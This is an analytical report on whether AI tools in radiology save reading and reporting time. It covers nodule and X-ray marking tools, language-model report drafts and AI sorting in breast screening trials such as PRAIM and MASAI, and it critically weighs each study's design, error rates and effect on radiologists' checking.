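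The radiologists reported nodules in 52.9% of the scans read with AI and 32.6% of those read without it. They recommended follow-up scans for 15.3% of people with AI and 7.4% without it. Even if the software made each nodule quicker to measure, the radiologists had many more to measure and describe. No participant had been diagnosed with lung cancer after about seven months, but that is too short a time to tell whether the additional findings were useful. Yee's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* gives two other explanations from the researchers for why AI did not save time. The tool may not have worked smoothly with the hospital's viewing software, and radiologists may check AI output more closely when a real patient's care depends on it.

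A hospital experiment in mammography found almost the same reading time with and without AI. Lee and colleagues switched a commercial tool on and off in alternate months for a year, while four experienced radiologists read 4,577 examinations. Reading times averaged 65.0 seconds with AI and 64.3 without, according to OC Academy's *How AI Assistance Alters Routine Mammography Outcomes* (2026). Alternating months is a sounder design than comparing one year with the next, because gradual changes in staff or equipment affect both arms about equally.

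In the same experiment, the number of cancers found rose from 11.5 to 22.3 per 1,000 examinations with AI. If the two arms were equal in size, these rates represent about 26 and 51 cancers, which are small enough counts that the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Patients were not assigned at random, and some came because of a symptom or an earlier suspicious result, so a few more such patients in the AI months could also have raised the figure. Radiologists judged 18.7% of these diagnostic examinations abnormal with AI and 12.1% without it. The additional abnormal results should have meant more work on some readings, so the unchanged average reading time suggests that radiologists saved time on others, as in the eye-tracking experiment.

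### Faster with marks

The largest recent time saving in routine practice comes from the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Paramasamy and colleagues compared documentation time for 19,190 chest CT examinations from the year before the hospital introduced a lung nodule tool with that for 20,133 from the year after. AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time* reports that the median fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes, or 14.6%. The researchers estimate that this would free about half of a full-time radiologist's time in a hospital with 20,000 to 22,000 such scans a year.

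The time saved varied widely. Hall (2026), in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*, reports a reduction of 25% for chest specialists and 2.6% for general radiologists. For patients referred by lung cancer and lung disease clinics, the median time fell by more than four minutes. Paramasamy and colleagues point out that finding and measuring nodules is often the main task on these scans, so the tool replaces work the radiologist would otherwise do by hand. On scans from the emergency department, documentation time rose by 7.1%. Doctors there usually order a chest CT for some other reason, so nodules may add to the radiologist's work.

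The biggest fall, from 28.5 to 16.8 minutes, is harder to attribute to AI. It was on scans synchronised with the patient's heartbeat, which doctors typically order to examine the heart or the large vessels around it, and it is difficult to see how a nodule tool could save almost 12 minutes on these. Something else may have changed in how the hospital handled them, and it could have affected other scans too. The researchers had no comparison group that would reveal such a change. They acknowledge that their timings include interruptions, and they did not measure the difficulty of the scans or the accuracy of the reports.

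Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, timed junior radiologists at two Beijing hospitals from loading the images to submitting a first report. They compared the change in drafting time for chest CT, where the hospitals had introduced an AI nodule tool, with the change for other CT scans read by the same radiologists. Across 185,044 reports, chest CT became 0.86 minutes slower relative to the other scans. But at Beijing Anzhen Hospital it became 0.70 minutes faster in the first year and 2.66 minutes faster in the second. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, which had only one year of data with AI, it became 0.90 minutes slower, though this difference could be due to chance.

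The overall slowdown is almost as large as the one at Changgung, even though Anzhen provided more than half of the reports. A change in the mix of hospitals probably explains this. Before AI, chest scans took about 9.2 minutes at Anzhen and 6.1 at Changgung. Anzhen, which adopted the tool first, supplied 21% of the chest scans from before AI and 75% of those from after. This shift would have raised the pooled average even if the tool had no effect. The separate results for each hospital are more informative, and suggest that a test in the first few months could miss a later time saving. However, the second year at Anzhen overlapped with the pandemic, when the patients sent for chest CT may have been different.

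There is less evidence on reading time for prostate MRI. The review *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* cites only four of its 23 papers for gains in workflow, and the largest reduction in reporting time it found was 56%. Some of the tools outline the prostate and calculate its volume, which the radiologist would otherwise have to measure.

Chest X-rays need little measuring, so any time saved has to come mainly from searching, checking or reporting. In the paper by Shin and colleagues, all the time saved was on X-rays where the AI found nothing. The average reading time for these fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when radiologists could see the AI's result. X-rays where the AI found something took an average of 18.4 seconds without the result and 18.6 with it.

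The mix of X-rays changed, although the paper's average times seem to imply that it didn't. The AI found something on 44.5% of X-rays in the months without results and 37.4% in the months with them. If the mix had stayed constant, the overall saving would have been about 1.2 seconds instead of 1.5. The researchers suspect that radiologists used the scores on the worklist to pick out easier X-rays. The researchers also excluded 2,472 readings with outlying times, which could have removed some cases in which a mark took a long time to check.

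*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a reader experiment from Singapore, found the same division, with AI saving an average of 18.0 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11.1 seconds on those with it. But Shin and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues at a health screening centre, where the median reading time for a chest X-ray rose from 14 to 19 seconds with AI. Normal X-rays took longer to read there, and abnormal ones took less time. The tool was from the same company but detected fewer kinds of abnormality and displayed its results differently.

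### When speed comes from the experiment or from skipped checks

The design of an experiment can make an AI tool look fast. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, found that AI halved the median reading time, from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds. Six radiologists read 258 cases, each with a lesion, and half of the lesions were malignant. Without AI, they had to draw a box around the lesion and score it, whereas with AI they only had to adjust a box that was already there. All of them used AI in the second session, two weeks after they had first seen the same cases, and nobody had to write a report. Several of these features would shorten the readings even if the AI's advice were useless. Employees of the company that makes the tool also co-wrote the paper.

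Faster reading can also mean that radiologists check the marks less carefully. Lemke and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, tested four commercial tools on chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read every case five times, once without AI and once with each tool, with at least two weeks between readings. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that three of the five were faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and that four felt more confident.

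None of the tools consistently made the radiologists more accurate. For fluid around the lungs and for nodules, several pairings of radiologist and tool were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because they produced more false positives. A false mark adds reading time only if the radiologist examines it. A radiologist who accepts it without checking it properly can finish sooner, but the timings do not show how often this happened. Familiarity may also have contributed to the speed, since by the last session each radiologist had seen every X-ray four times, although the researchers shuffled the cases to limit this.

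### Where the saved seconds come from

The head CT and aneurysm tools had little manual work to replace. Radiologists using them had to decide whether a bleed or a bulge was present, and most of the marks they checked were wrong. At Erasmus, the clearest plausible time savings were on scans where radiologists would have had to find and measure nodules anyway. The trial in Seoul shows that this advantage can disappear when the tool leads radiologists to report many more nodules. Before buying a tool, a department could estimate whether it would save time by running it silently on a few weeks of its own scans and counting the false marks. It would still have to time real readings to learn how much time each false mark adds.

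On chest X-rays and mammograms, by contrast, much of the saving came from studies that turned out to be normal or had no marks. Reading times alone can't show whether this saving is harmless. It may be if a reassuring result only helps the radiologist decide and dictate faster. But if the radiologist also searches less, the department loses part of the independent check that could catch a finding the AI missed.

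## AI that drafts the report

A radiologist who works with marks still has to write the report. When a language model drafts it, the text is ready when the radiologist opens the study, and the radiologist checks it against the images and corrects it. A draft could save more time than marks do, because it replaces much of the dictation. It also gives the radiologist a proposed answer for the whole study, including parts that a marking tool would not cover.

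### From composing to editing

Radiologists who write a report from scratch have to search the images, because they can report only what they have found. Many already start from a template of normal sentences and change the ones that don't apply, but they know the template isn't based on the patient's images. An AI draft, by contrast, describes the particular patient and may well be right.

Suppose the patient with sudden chest pain has a small pneumothorax on the right and nothing else wrong. If the draft mentions fluid at the base of the left lung, the radiologist can look there, see none and delete the sentence. If the draft leaves out the pneumothorax, the radiologist will find it only by searching the image independently, or by thinking of pneumothorax and looking for one. If the draft contains the words "no pneumothorax", the radiologist at least has a statement to check, but the same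 words are correct in most chest X-ray reports and are easy to skim over.

Software that checks medical text also has difficulty noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find errors planted in notes of medical consultations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, eight versions of the checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the researchers had added or altered a fact, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when they had removed one. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the conversation, then looked for each one in the note. A radiologist could do something similar by searching the images before reading the draft.

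People may not share the weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing such notes caught omissions about as often as other objective errors. But those physicians were checking notes of consultations, whereas a radiologist has to find the missing item in an image. Fluent, confident wording may also make people trust a draft more than they should. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no direct test of it.

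Several papers indicate how often unedited AI drafts contain errors. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found at least one omission in 12.7% of AI-written reports and 8.0% of the original ones. Incorrect sentences were almost equally common in both, at 12.3% and 11.0%, so the AI reports were worse mainly because they left more out. Other models err more by adding unsupported statements. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist who has led two experiments on drafts, estimates in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* that 15–20% of generated reports contain them.

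### From simulated drafts to live use

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, December 2024) describes a small pilot that simulated an AI drafting tool. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, wrote drafts for 20 chest CT scans from the original human reports, then added one to three errors to half the drafts. One radiologist and two residents each reported about half the scans from a draft and the rest from a normal template. The median time from opening a scan to signing the report was 573 seconds with the template and 435 with the draft.

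One reader's mean time fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015. An independent radiologist counted about eight clinically significant errors in 30 reports that began as drafts and 11 in 29 that began as templates. These numbers are too small to show whether readers caught the planted errors. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, which helps readers catch false findings but not missing ones. Four of the researchers worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

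Six months later, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from live care. It studied a model that Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system around Chicago, had built for its own radiologists. The model drafts reports for X-rays of any part of the body from the images, one earlier study, the reason for the examination and the name of the radiologist who will read the images. The draft was typically ready within seconds of the scan. Radiologists could select it as a template in their usual dictation software, or ignore it.

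Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used the draft for 11,980 X-rays, including 9,791 chest X-rays. The researchers compared these with the same number of X-rays that the same radiologists had read just before they first used the model, with the same proportion of chest X-rays. They left out X-rays that involved a trainee, so reading time was not split between two people.

Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. The researchers still found a saving when they excluded each radiologist in turn, so it did not depend on any one of them. Radiologists in the same specialties who did not use the drafts showed no change over the period, so a general speed-up in the department is unlikely to explain the saving. The paper also converts the time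 saved into fewer radiologist shifts.

Radiologists reviewed 800 reports, half from before the model and half from after, without knowing which had begun as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality, and omissions were no more common with the drafts. Radiologists correct signed reports by attaching notes called addenda. There were 16 addenda among the earlier reports and 17 among those written with a draft.

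Radiologists usually changed the model's draft before signing the report. The researchers compared each draft with the final report using the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, added or deleted, divided by the number of words in the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for the others, so a typical 40-word draft would have needed about 12 changes for a chest X-ray and 25 for the others. The rate was at least 0.16 in three-quarters of the chest reports.

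The word error rate between the draft and the final report is good evidence of how much the radiologist edited, but poor evidence of how well they checked the draft. Changing "no pneumothorax" to "small pneumothorax" counts as one substitution, whereas rewriting a correct sentence in one's own style could count as ten. If the draft omits a finding and the radiologist doesn't notice, the word error rate doesn't change. Measuring the catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that the radiologist corrects, would require an independent record of which drafts were wrong.

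A separate part of the paper shows how such an error could arise. The team ran background software that searched the model's drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces needing urgent attention. Radiologists' final reports contained 33 such cases, and the software flagged 24 of them. In eight of the other nine, the radiologist described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The count comes from the radiologists' reports, so it cannot include a pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the model missed.

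### How many errors could the comparison have missed?

The first limit on Northwestern's result is that radiologists chose when to use a draft. The earlier set consists of consecutive X-rays, while the later set contains only those reported with a draft. If radiologists preferred drafts for straightforward X-rays, the later set would be faster to report and less prone to error even if the model contributed nothing. Both sets had a similar mix of body parts, but a healthy person's chest X-ray is usually easier to report than that of a patient in intensive care. The comparison group of non-users cannot correct for this because nobody selected X-rays in that group.

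The researchers also included only radiologists who had used the drafts at least ten times, so the results would leave out anyone who found them slow or unreliable and gave up after a few X-rays. Counting every X-ray read after drafts became available, whether or not the radiologist used one, would avoid both problems.

The second limit is that addenda are very rare. With 16 in one set and 17 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 2.1, so the data are compatible with even a doubling of the correction rate.

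A larger gap is that addenda miss the errors nobody corrects. *RadCLARE*, a paper on software that looks for mistakes in reports, cites an everyday error rate of 3–5% in radiology. If 4% of the 11,980 earlier reports contained an error, about 480 were faulty, but there were only 16 addenda, or one for every 30 faulty reports. If drafts raised the error rate by half, to 6%, there would be about 240 more faulty reports, but the expected number of addenda would rise only from 16 to 24, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. This calculation is rough because the 4% figure does not come from Northwestern and includes mistakes that matter little to patients.

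Peer review can find errors that nobody has reported, so it is the better test, but it covered only 400 reports from each period. If the reviewers had found serious errors in 4% of each set (16 reports), the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be ±2.7 percentage points. Across all 11,980 reports, a rise of that size would mean more than 300 additional reports with serious errors. The reviewers actually used a four-point scale, which can detect smaller shifts than an error count. But they agreed unanimously on the clinical score for only 61% of the studies they rated, which makes small shifts harder to detect.

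The result rules out a collapse in quality among the X-rays for which radiologists chose to use drafts, but it doesn't rule out a rise in errors of around 50%. That increase would matter a great deal to a department that reports hundreds of thousands of X-rays a year.

### Larger savings and weaker comparisons

The same group then tested drafts for CT. Carey (2025), in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, previewed results from 52,230 CT studies, most of them of the brain, abdomen or chest. Drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, or nearly a quarter of the reporting time, which implies a report took roughly 24 minutes without one. The rate of addenda again did not change. Radiologists could still choose whether to use the draft, and the comparison studies were a random sample of their reads from just before drafts were introduced. The much larger saving is plausible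 because CT reports are longer. But selection could also have a larger effect, since reporting times for routine and complicated CTs may differ by many minutes.

Hong and colleagues had five radiologists report 758 chest X-rays without AI and then, in a second session, with AI drafts. The radiologists could not choose when to use the drafts. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* gives average reading times of 34.2 seconds without drafts and 19.8 with them, a cut of 42%. Sensitivity for abnormalities of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, rose from 77.7% to 87.4%. The session with drafts always came second, so practice may account for some of the time saved. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues point out that the study's corresponding author was an employee of the company that developed the model.

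A second paper by Hong and colleagues makes a different comparison, between times of 25.8 and 19.3 seconds. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the first is from the start of an experiment with drafts and the second is from the end. During that experiment, the share of drafts that radiologists accepted without changing a word rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. This could have happened without any improvement in the model. The radiologists may have learned which drafts they could trust, or they may have become less critical, and the times and acceptance rates are not enough to tell which.

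One reader in the first experiment got slower, and was sceptical of the drafts throughout, while the others tended to accept them. A single reader is weak evidence, but this is what one would expect if checking every sentence takes longer than writing a short report. A normal chest X-ray may need only a line or two of dictation, which a stock phrase can supply.

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two junior radiologists independently reported each of 296 patients' chest X-rays at three Chinese hospitals, one with an AI draft and one without, so neither had to read the same X-ray twice. Reports took an average of 120.6 seconds with the draft and 147.6 without, a saving of 18.3%. The saving was not limited to easy X-rays, as it was still 16.4% for those with three or more findings. Experts also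 gave the reports written with drafts slightly higher scores for quality. The published times exclude the work of a senior radiologist who revised every report before it went out, which the drafts may have lengthened or shortened.

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, at a hospital in Singapore, of a tool that turns AI findings into report text. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then reported the same ones with the tool at least four weeks later. The median time from opening an X-ray to finalising the report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays the AI classed as normal, it fell from two minutes to 12 seconds.

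The true time saving may well be large, but 73% is not a reliable estimate of it. The radiologists had seen every X-ray before, they had to use the tool, and a different computer system recorded the times in each session. The unaided medians also appear to be in whole minutes, which is coarse for such short tasks.

In the Singapore study, radiologists removed at least one AI finding from 46.7% of the reports and added a finding that the AI had not flagged to 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues interpret both figures as signs of vigilance. The removals show that radiologists rejected many suggestions, but the tool required them to accept or reject each one. It did not require them to look for anything it had left out. They may have added so few findings because the AI missed very little, or because they seldom searched beyond its list. The same radiologists had already reported the same X-rays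 without AI, but the researchers did not check whether any findings in those reports were missing from the later ones.

The largest proportional time saving on CT appears in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which describes a model that reads three-dimensional scans. The mean reported time to interpret a scan and prepare the report fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes when readers could copy and edit the AI's text. The paper calls its survey findings preliminary perceptions and leaves accuracy and safety for separate evaluation.

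These papers are typical of a large literature with weak evidence on the outcomes that matter here. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 papers published up to May 2026. They judged none to have a low risk of bias, and only five were prospective or took place in real clinical work. In about two-thirds, the AI drafted the reports without a clinician. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence on both safety and workflow as very low, and they did not pool results because no two papers measured the same outcome in a compatible way.

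The review's individual results are mixed. In one paper, AI help shortened the reading of brain MRI scans from 61 to 53 seconds. In another, a model drafted only the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report. Radiologists spent 18.3 seconds editing these drafts, compared with 12.2 seconds for the human baseline, and changed about twice as many words. On safety, the review cites a large chest X-ray experiment in which readers rated unedited AI reports and radiologists' reports. They noted a missed finding in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' reports, and a false finding in 11.3%, compared with 9.7%. The gap is small, but it was measured before any editing, so it is little evidence of what radiologists do with the drafts.

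### Typing or looking

Radiologists can save documentation time by dictating less, by spending less time on the images, or both. Only spending less time on the images weakens their check on the AI. Most of the timings above run from opening the study to finishing the report, so they combine dictation with image reading. Two experiments come closer to separating them.

At ten private radiology centres in Switzerland, Rizk and colleagues divided 1,285 knee MRI examinations among three workflows. Radiologists reported some without AI, some with the AI's results displayed beside the images, and some with those results already written into the report template. Dargan, in the 2025 conference bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America, reports that prefilled templates cut reporting time by 13.4% overall and by 17.5% for general radiologists. Displaying the results beside the images did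 not save time and sometimes made reporting slightly slower.

Radiologists saved no time when the AI's findings were on the screen but not in the report. This suggests that the time saved with drafted reports came from less writing, not from less looking. But radiologists may also look less closely when a finding is already written into the report, because it seems more settled than one in a separate window. Dargan gives no results on accuracy that could show whether they did.

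In the second experiment, *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), six residents and two medical students reported 35 chest X-rays in three ways while a camera tracked where they looked. They first typed free text, then filled in a form with a menu for each finding, and finally corrected the same form after an AI had filled it in. The table gives the average seconds per X-ray. Gaze time is how long their eyes rested on each part of the screen.

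| | Free text | Blank form | Form filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced: total time | 114.0 | 51.0 | 31.1 |
| – gaze on the X-ray | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| – gaze on the report | 13.6 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| More experienced: total time | 62.2 | 23.6 | 18.8 |
| – gaze on the X-ray | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| – gaze on the report | 9.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Across all eight readers, the total time fell from 88 seconds with free text to 37 with the blank form and 25 with the AI's suggestions, so the form alone, without AI, accounts for about four-fifths of the reduction. When an AI drafting tool also introduces a new report format, time saved by the format could be credited to the AI.

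The AI's suggestions did not reduce the time more experienced readers spent looking at the X-ray. Their total time fell by about five seconds, presumably because they made fewer menu selections, though the difference could be due to chance. The less experienced readers saved 20 seconds, almost eight of them from looking at the X-ray for about half as long as they had with the blank form. With four readers in each group, the differences in gaze time between the two forms were not statistically significant. Everyone also used the three methods in the same order on the same X-rays, so they may have needed less time to look by the last session.

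Accuracy improved with the AI's suggestions, but this doesn't show that looking less did no harm, because Khoobi and colleagues scored only the findings listed on the form, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The form had no line for a pneumothorax or a broken rib. With either form, readers looked less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs. Overlooking something there would not have lowered a reader's score.

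The Northwestern data also suggest that the time saved may not have come entirely from dictating fewer words. If it had, radiologists should have saved less time on other X-rays than on chest X-rays, because they rewrote about twice as large a share of the draft. The researchers found no evidence that they did. However, the test for such a difference was weak, and radiologists may be able to replace whole phrases quickly.

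The 12 seconds for a normal chest X-ray in Singapore is close to the average of 13.1 seconds that radiologists timed by Shin and colleagues spent on normal chest X-rays without seeing any AI results. It may therefore be enough time for an ordinary look and a click, with nearly all the saving coming from the text. But the radiologist could also be just glancing at a screen already showing "normal".

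The evidence is strongest that drafts save time on writing, especially for radiologists with some experience. Drafts may also reduce the time spent looking at images, but the evidence for this comes mainly from beginners and is inconclusive. For the large deployments in live care, nobody can yet tell how much of the saving comes from each. A hospital could find out more by logging which images radiologists open and how long they scroll through them before they first edit the draft. It could also withhold the draft for a random sample of studies until the radiologist has recorded their own findings, then count how often the draft omitted one of those findings.

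## AI that sorts screening mammograms

Sorting changes how many radiologists read a study, unlike marks and drafts, which change how a radiologist works on it. In breast screening programmes with double reading, every mammogram gets two readers. But more than 99% of screening mammograms come from women without breast cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images. If software could pick out the mammograms least likely to show cancer, a programme could assign one reader or none to those and two to the rest.

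### One reader, two or none

The software scores how suspicious the images look. Transpara, a commercial tool used in Sweden and Denmark, gives a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. The screening programme then chooses a cut-off score.

Four European projects have used such software in different ways. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues) reports the results of PRAIM, which took place within the German national screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. The Capital Region of Denmark has sorted mammograms with AI since November 2021, and *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography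 Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compares the programme before and after the change. A Spanish trial went furthest, because no radiologist had to read the mammograms that the AI rated low-risk (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*).

| | Mammograms the AI finds least suspicious | Mammograms the AI finds most suspicious |
|---|---|---|
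| PRAIM (Germany) | Two readers, with a "normal" tag | Two readers, with an alert if a reader passes the mammogram |
| MASAI (Sweden) | One reader (scores 1–9) | Two readers (score 10) |
| Capital Region (Denmark) | One reader (scores 1–5, later 1–7) | Two readers |
| Spanish trial | No reader | Two readers |

If a programme that reads every mammogram twice moves a share *p* of them to a single reader, the number of reads falls by a fraction *p*/2. In Denmark, 66.9% of mammograms went to a single reader, and reads fell by 33.5%. This reduction follows from the sorting rule, whereas AI that marks images or drafts reports saves time only if radiologists work faster. Single reading can remove at most half of all reads, so a programme that wants to save more has to leave some mammograms without a human reader.

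A radiologist who relies too much on AI marks may overlook something, but in double reading a colleague still has a chance to see it. Under the Swedish and Danish rules, only one radiologist reads the mammograms that the AI scores low, so no colleague can catch a cancer which that reader misses.

### PRAIM and the 16-second reading

PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal, and the tag appeared in the worklist before the radiologist opened the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software had a "safety net". If the radiologist read the mammogram and judged it unsuspicious, the software then showed an alert and the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

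The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for safety-net examinations. PRAIM has no times for readings without AI, so the 14-second difference between the first two groups can't be taken as time saved by the tag. Radiologists might have read the tagged examinations just as quickly without it, since images that look normal to software often look simple to a person too, as Shin and colleagues found with chest X-rays. Safety-net examinations are some of the hardest images, and the alert prompts the radiologist to look twice, so the 99 seconds don't measure how much time an alert adds either.

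With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With AI, they recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Safety-net alerts led to 204 of the cancer diagnoses, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of these anyway.

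These rates depend on a statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some read all the examinations tagged as normal in that viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious images. This moved cancers into the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan, and they weighted the results to balance the two groups by the AI's prediction and the pair of radiologists. Before weighting, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. The adjustment is sensible and the result held up in several checks, but the apparent absence of additional recalls depends on the adjustment. Staff of Vara, which makes the software, co-wrote the paper.

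### MASAI

MASAI avoids this problem because software assigned the women to the two groups at random. Of the 105,915 women in the analysis, 53,043 had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard double reading. Radiologists using the AI saw its risk score from the start but were told to turn on its marks only at the end of the reading. They were also told to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

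| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| – without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer reads, found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and had almost the same number of false positives. Only 7.2% of the women in the AI group had a score of 10, so nearly all had one reader instead of two, and reads fell by close to the maximum of 50%.

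An interval cancer is one found after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers are the best available test of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The study met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases".

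Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if the number of interval cancers doesn't fall. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have surfaced after the two years, in which case finding them early may help the woman, or never, in which case she is treated unnecessarily. It is somewhat reassuring that the additional cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers (those still confined to the milk ducts).

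MASAI is strong evidence that a programme can remove almost half of its reads without finding fewer cancers. Why this worked is less clear, because the trial changed three things at once. One radiologist read most women's mammograms instead of two, that radiologist knew the risk score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring mammograms. The marks and scores could have helped radiologists find more cancers than were missed without a second reader. A programme that adopted only single reading might do worse.

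The trial also took place in one part of Sweden, with one AI product and 16 breast radiologists, 11 of whom read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, advises caution partly because no second randomised trial has shown higher detection. It advises even more caution about comparisons of a screening programme before and after it introduced AI.

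### Denmark before and after

Lauritzen and colleagues compared two groups of women from the Danish programme, 60,751 screened in the year or so before it introduced AI and 58,246 screened in the eleven months after. The share of women with a cancer found at screening rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and the share recalled fell from 3.09% to 2.46%.

Both changes have possible explanations besides the AI. The median gap since a woman's previous screening rose from 845 days in the first period to 993 in the second, which gave cancers more time to grow large enough to see. Ilse Vejborg, who runs the programme, compared women with similar gaps in a 2026 talk, *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*. Among those who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, detection still rose from 0.64% to 0.96%, so the longer gap is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The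 recall rate may have been returning to normal after an unusually high year when AI was introduced, since it was 2.5% in the previous screening round, according to the same talk.

A later analysis by Lauritzen and colleagues covers 270,974 women and includes interval cancers, which fell from 30.3% to 26.7% of all cancers. Over the same period, detection at screening rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000 women. Together, these figures imply that the rate of interval cancers stayed at about 2.8 per 1,000 women, and that their share fell because radiologists found more cancers at screening. As in Sweden, the result suggests that single reading does not miss many more cancers, but it is not evidence that single reading misses fewer.

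### Why half the reads is much less than half the work

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) calculates the saving as a share of radiologists' total working time, which none of the percentages above measure. In Norway, radiologists at 16 breast centres double-read 247,122 examinations in 2024. At one minute per read, this took 6.5 person-years, or 9% of the work of the centres' 70.7 full-time radiologist positions. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 4.5% of radiologists' working time, or about 19 minutes of a seven-hour day.

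The main reason is that breast radiologists spend most of their time on other tasks, such as examining women with symptoms. Reading a screening mammogram is also quick. In Norway, the median reading time was 25 seconds and the mean was 41 seconds, excluding readings of more than ten minutes. The researchers rounded up to a minute to avoid underestimating the work. With the measured mean, the saving would be about 3%. It would vary between centres, since reading took up 5% of radiologists' time at some and 21% at another.

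Additional recalls can cancel out the reading time that AI saves. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman, which is as long as 60 reads take. Vejborg estimates 30 to 50 reads. On the Norwegian assumptions, removing one reader saves about 4,100 hours a year, and 4,100 additional recalls would use up those hours. The recall rate would only have to rise from 3.2% to about 4.9% for that to happen. In MASAI, the 83 additional recalls would take about 83 hours and the 48,444 fewer reads would save about 800, so most of the saving would remain.

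Even the 800 hours may overstate the time saved, because a sorting rule removes second reads of the less suspicious mammograms, which are probably the quickest to read. In the German programme, readings took a mean of 39 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the others. If the programme dropped one reader for the 56.7% of examinations tagged as normal, it would do 28% fewer reads but save about 22% of the reading time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested a Google system on British mammograms, estimates that replacing the second reader on every examination would cut reading time by 32%, again well short of half.

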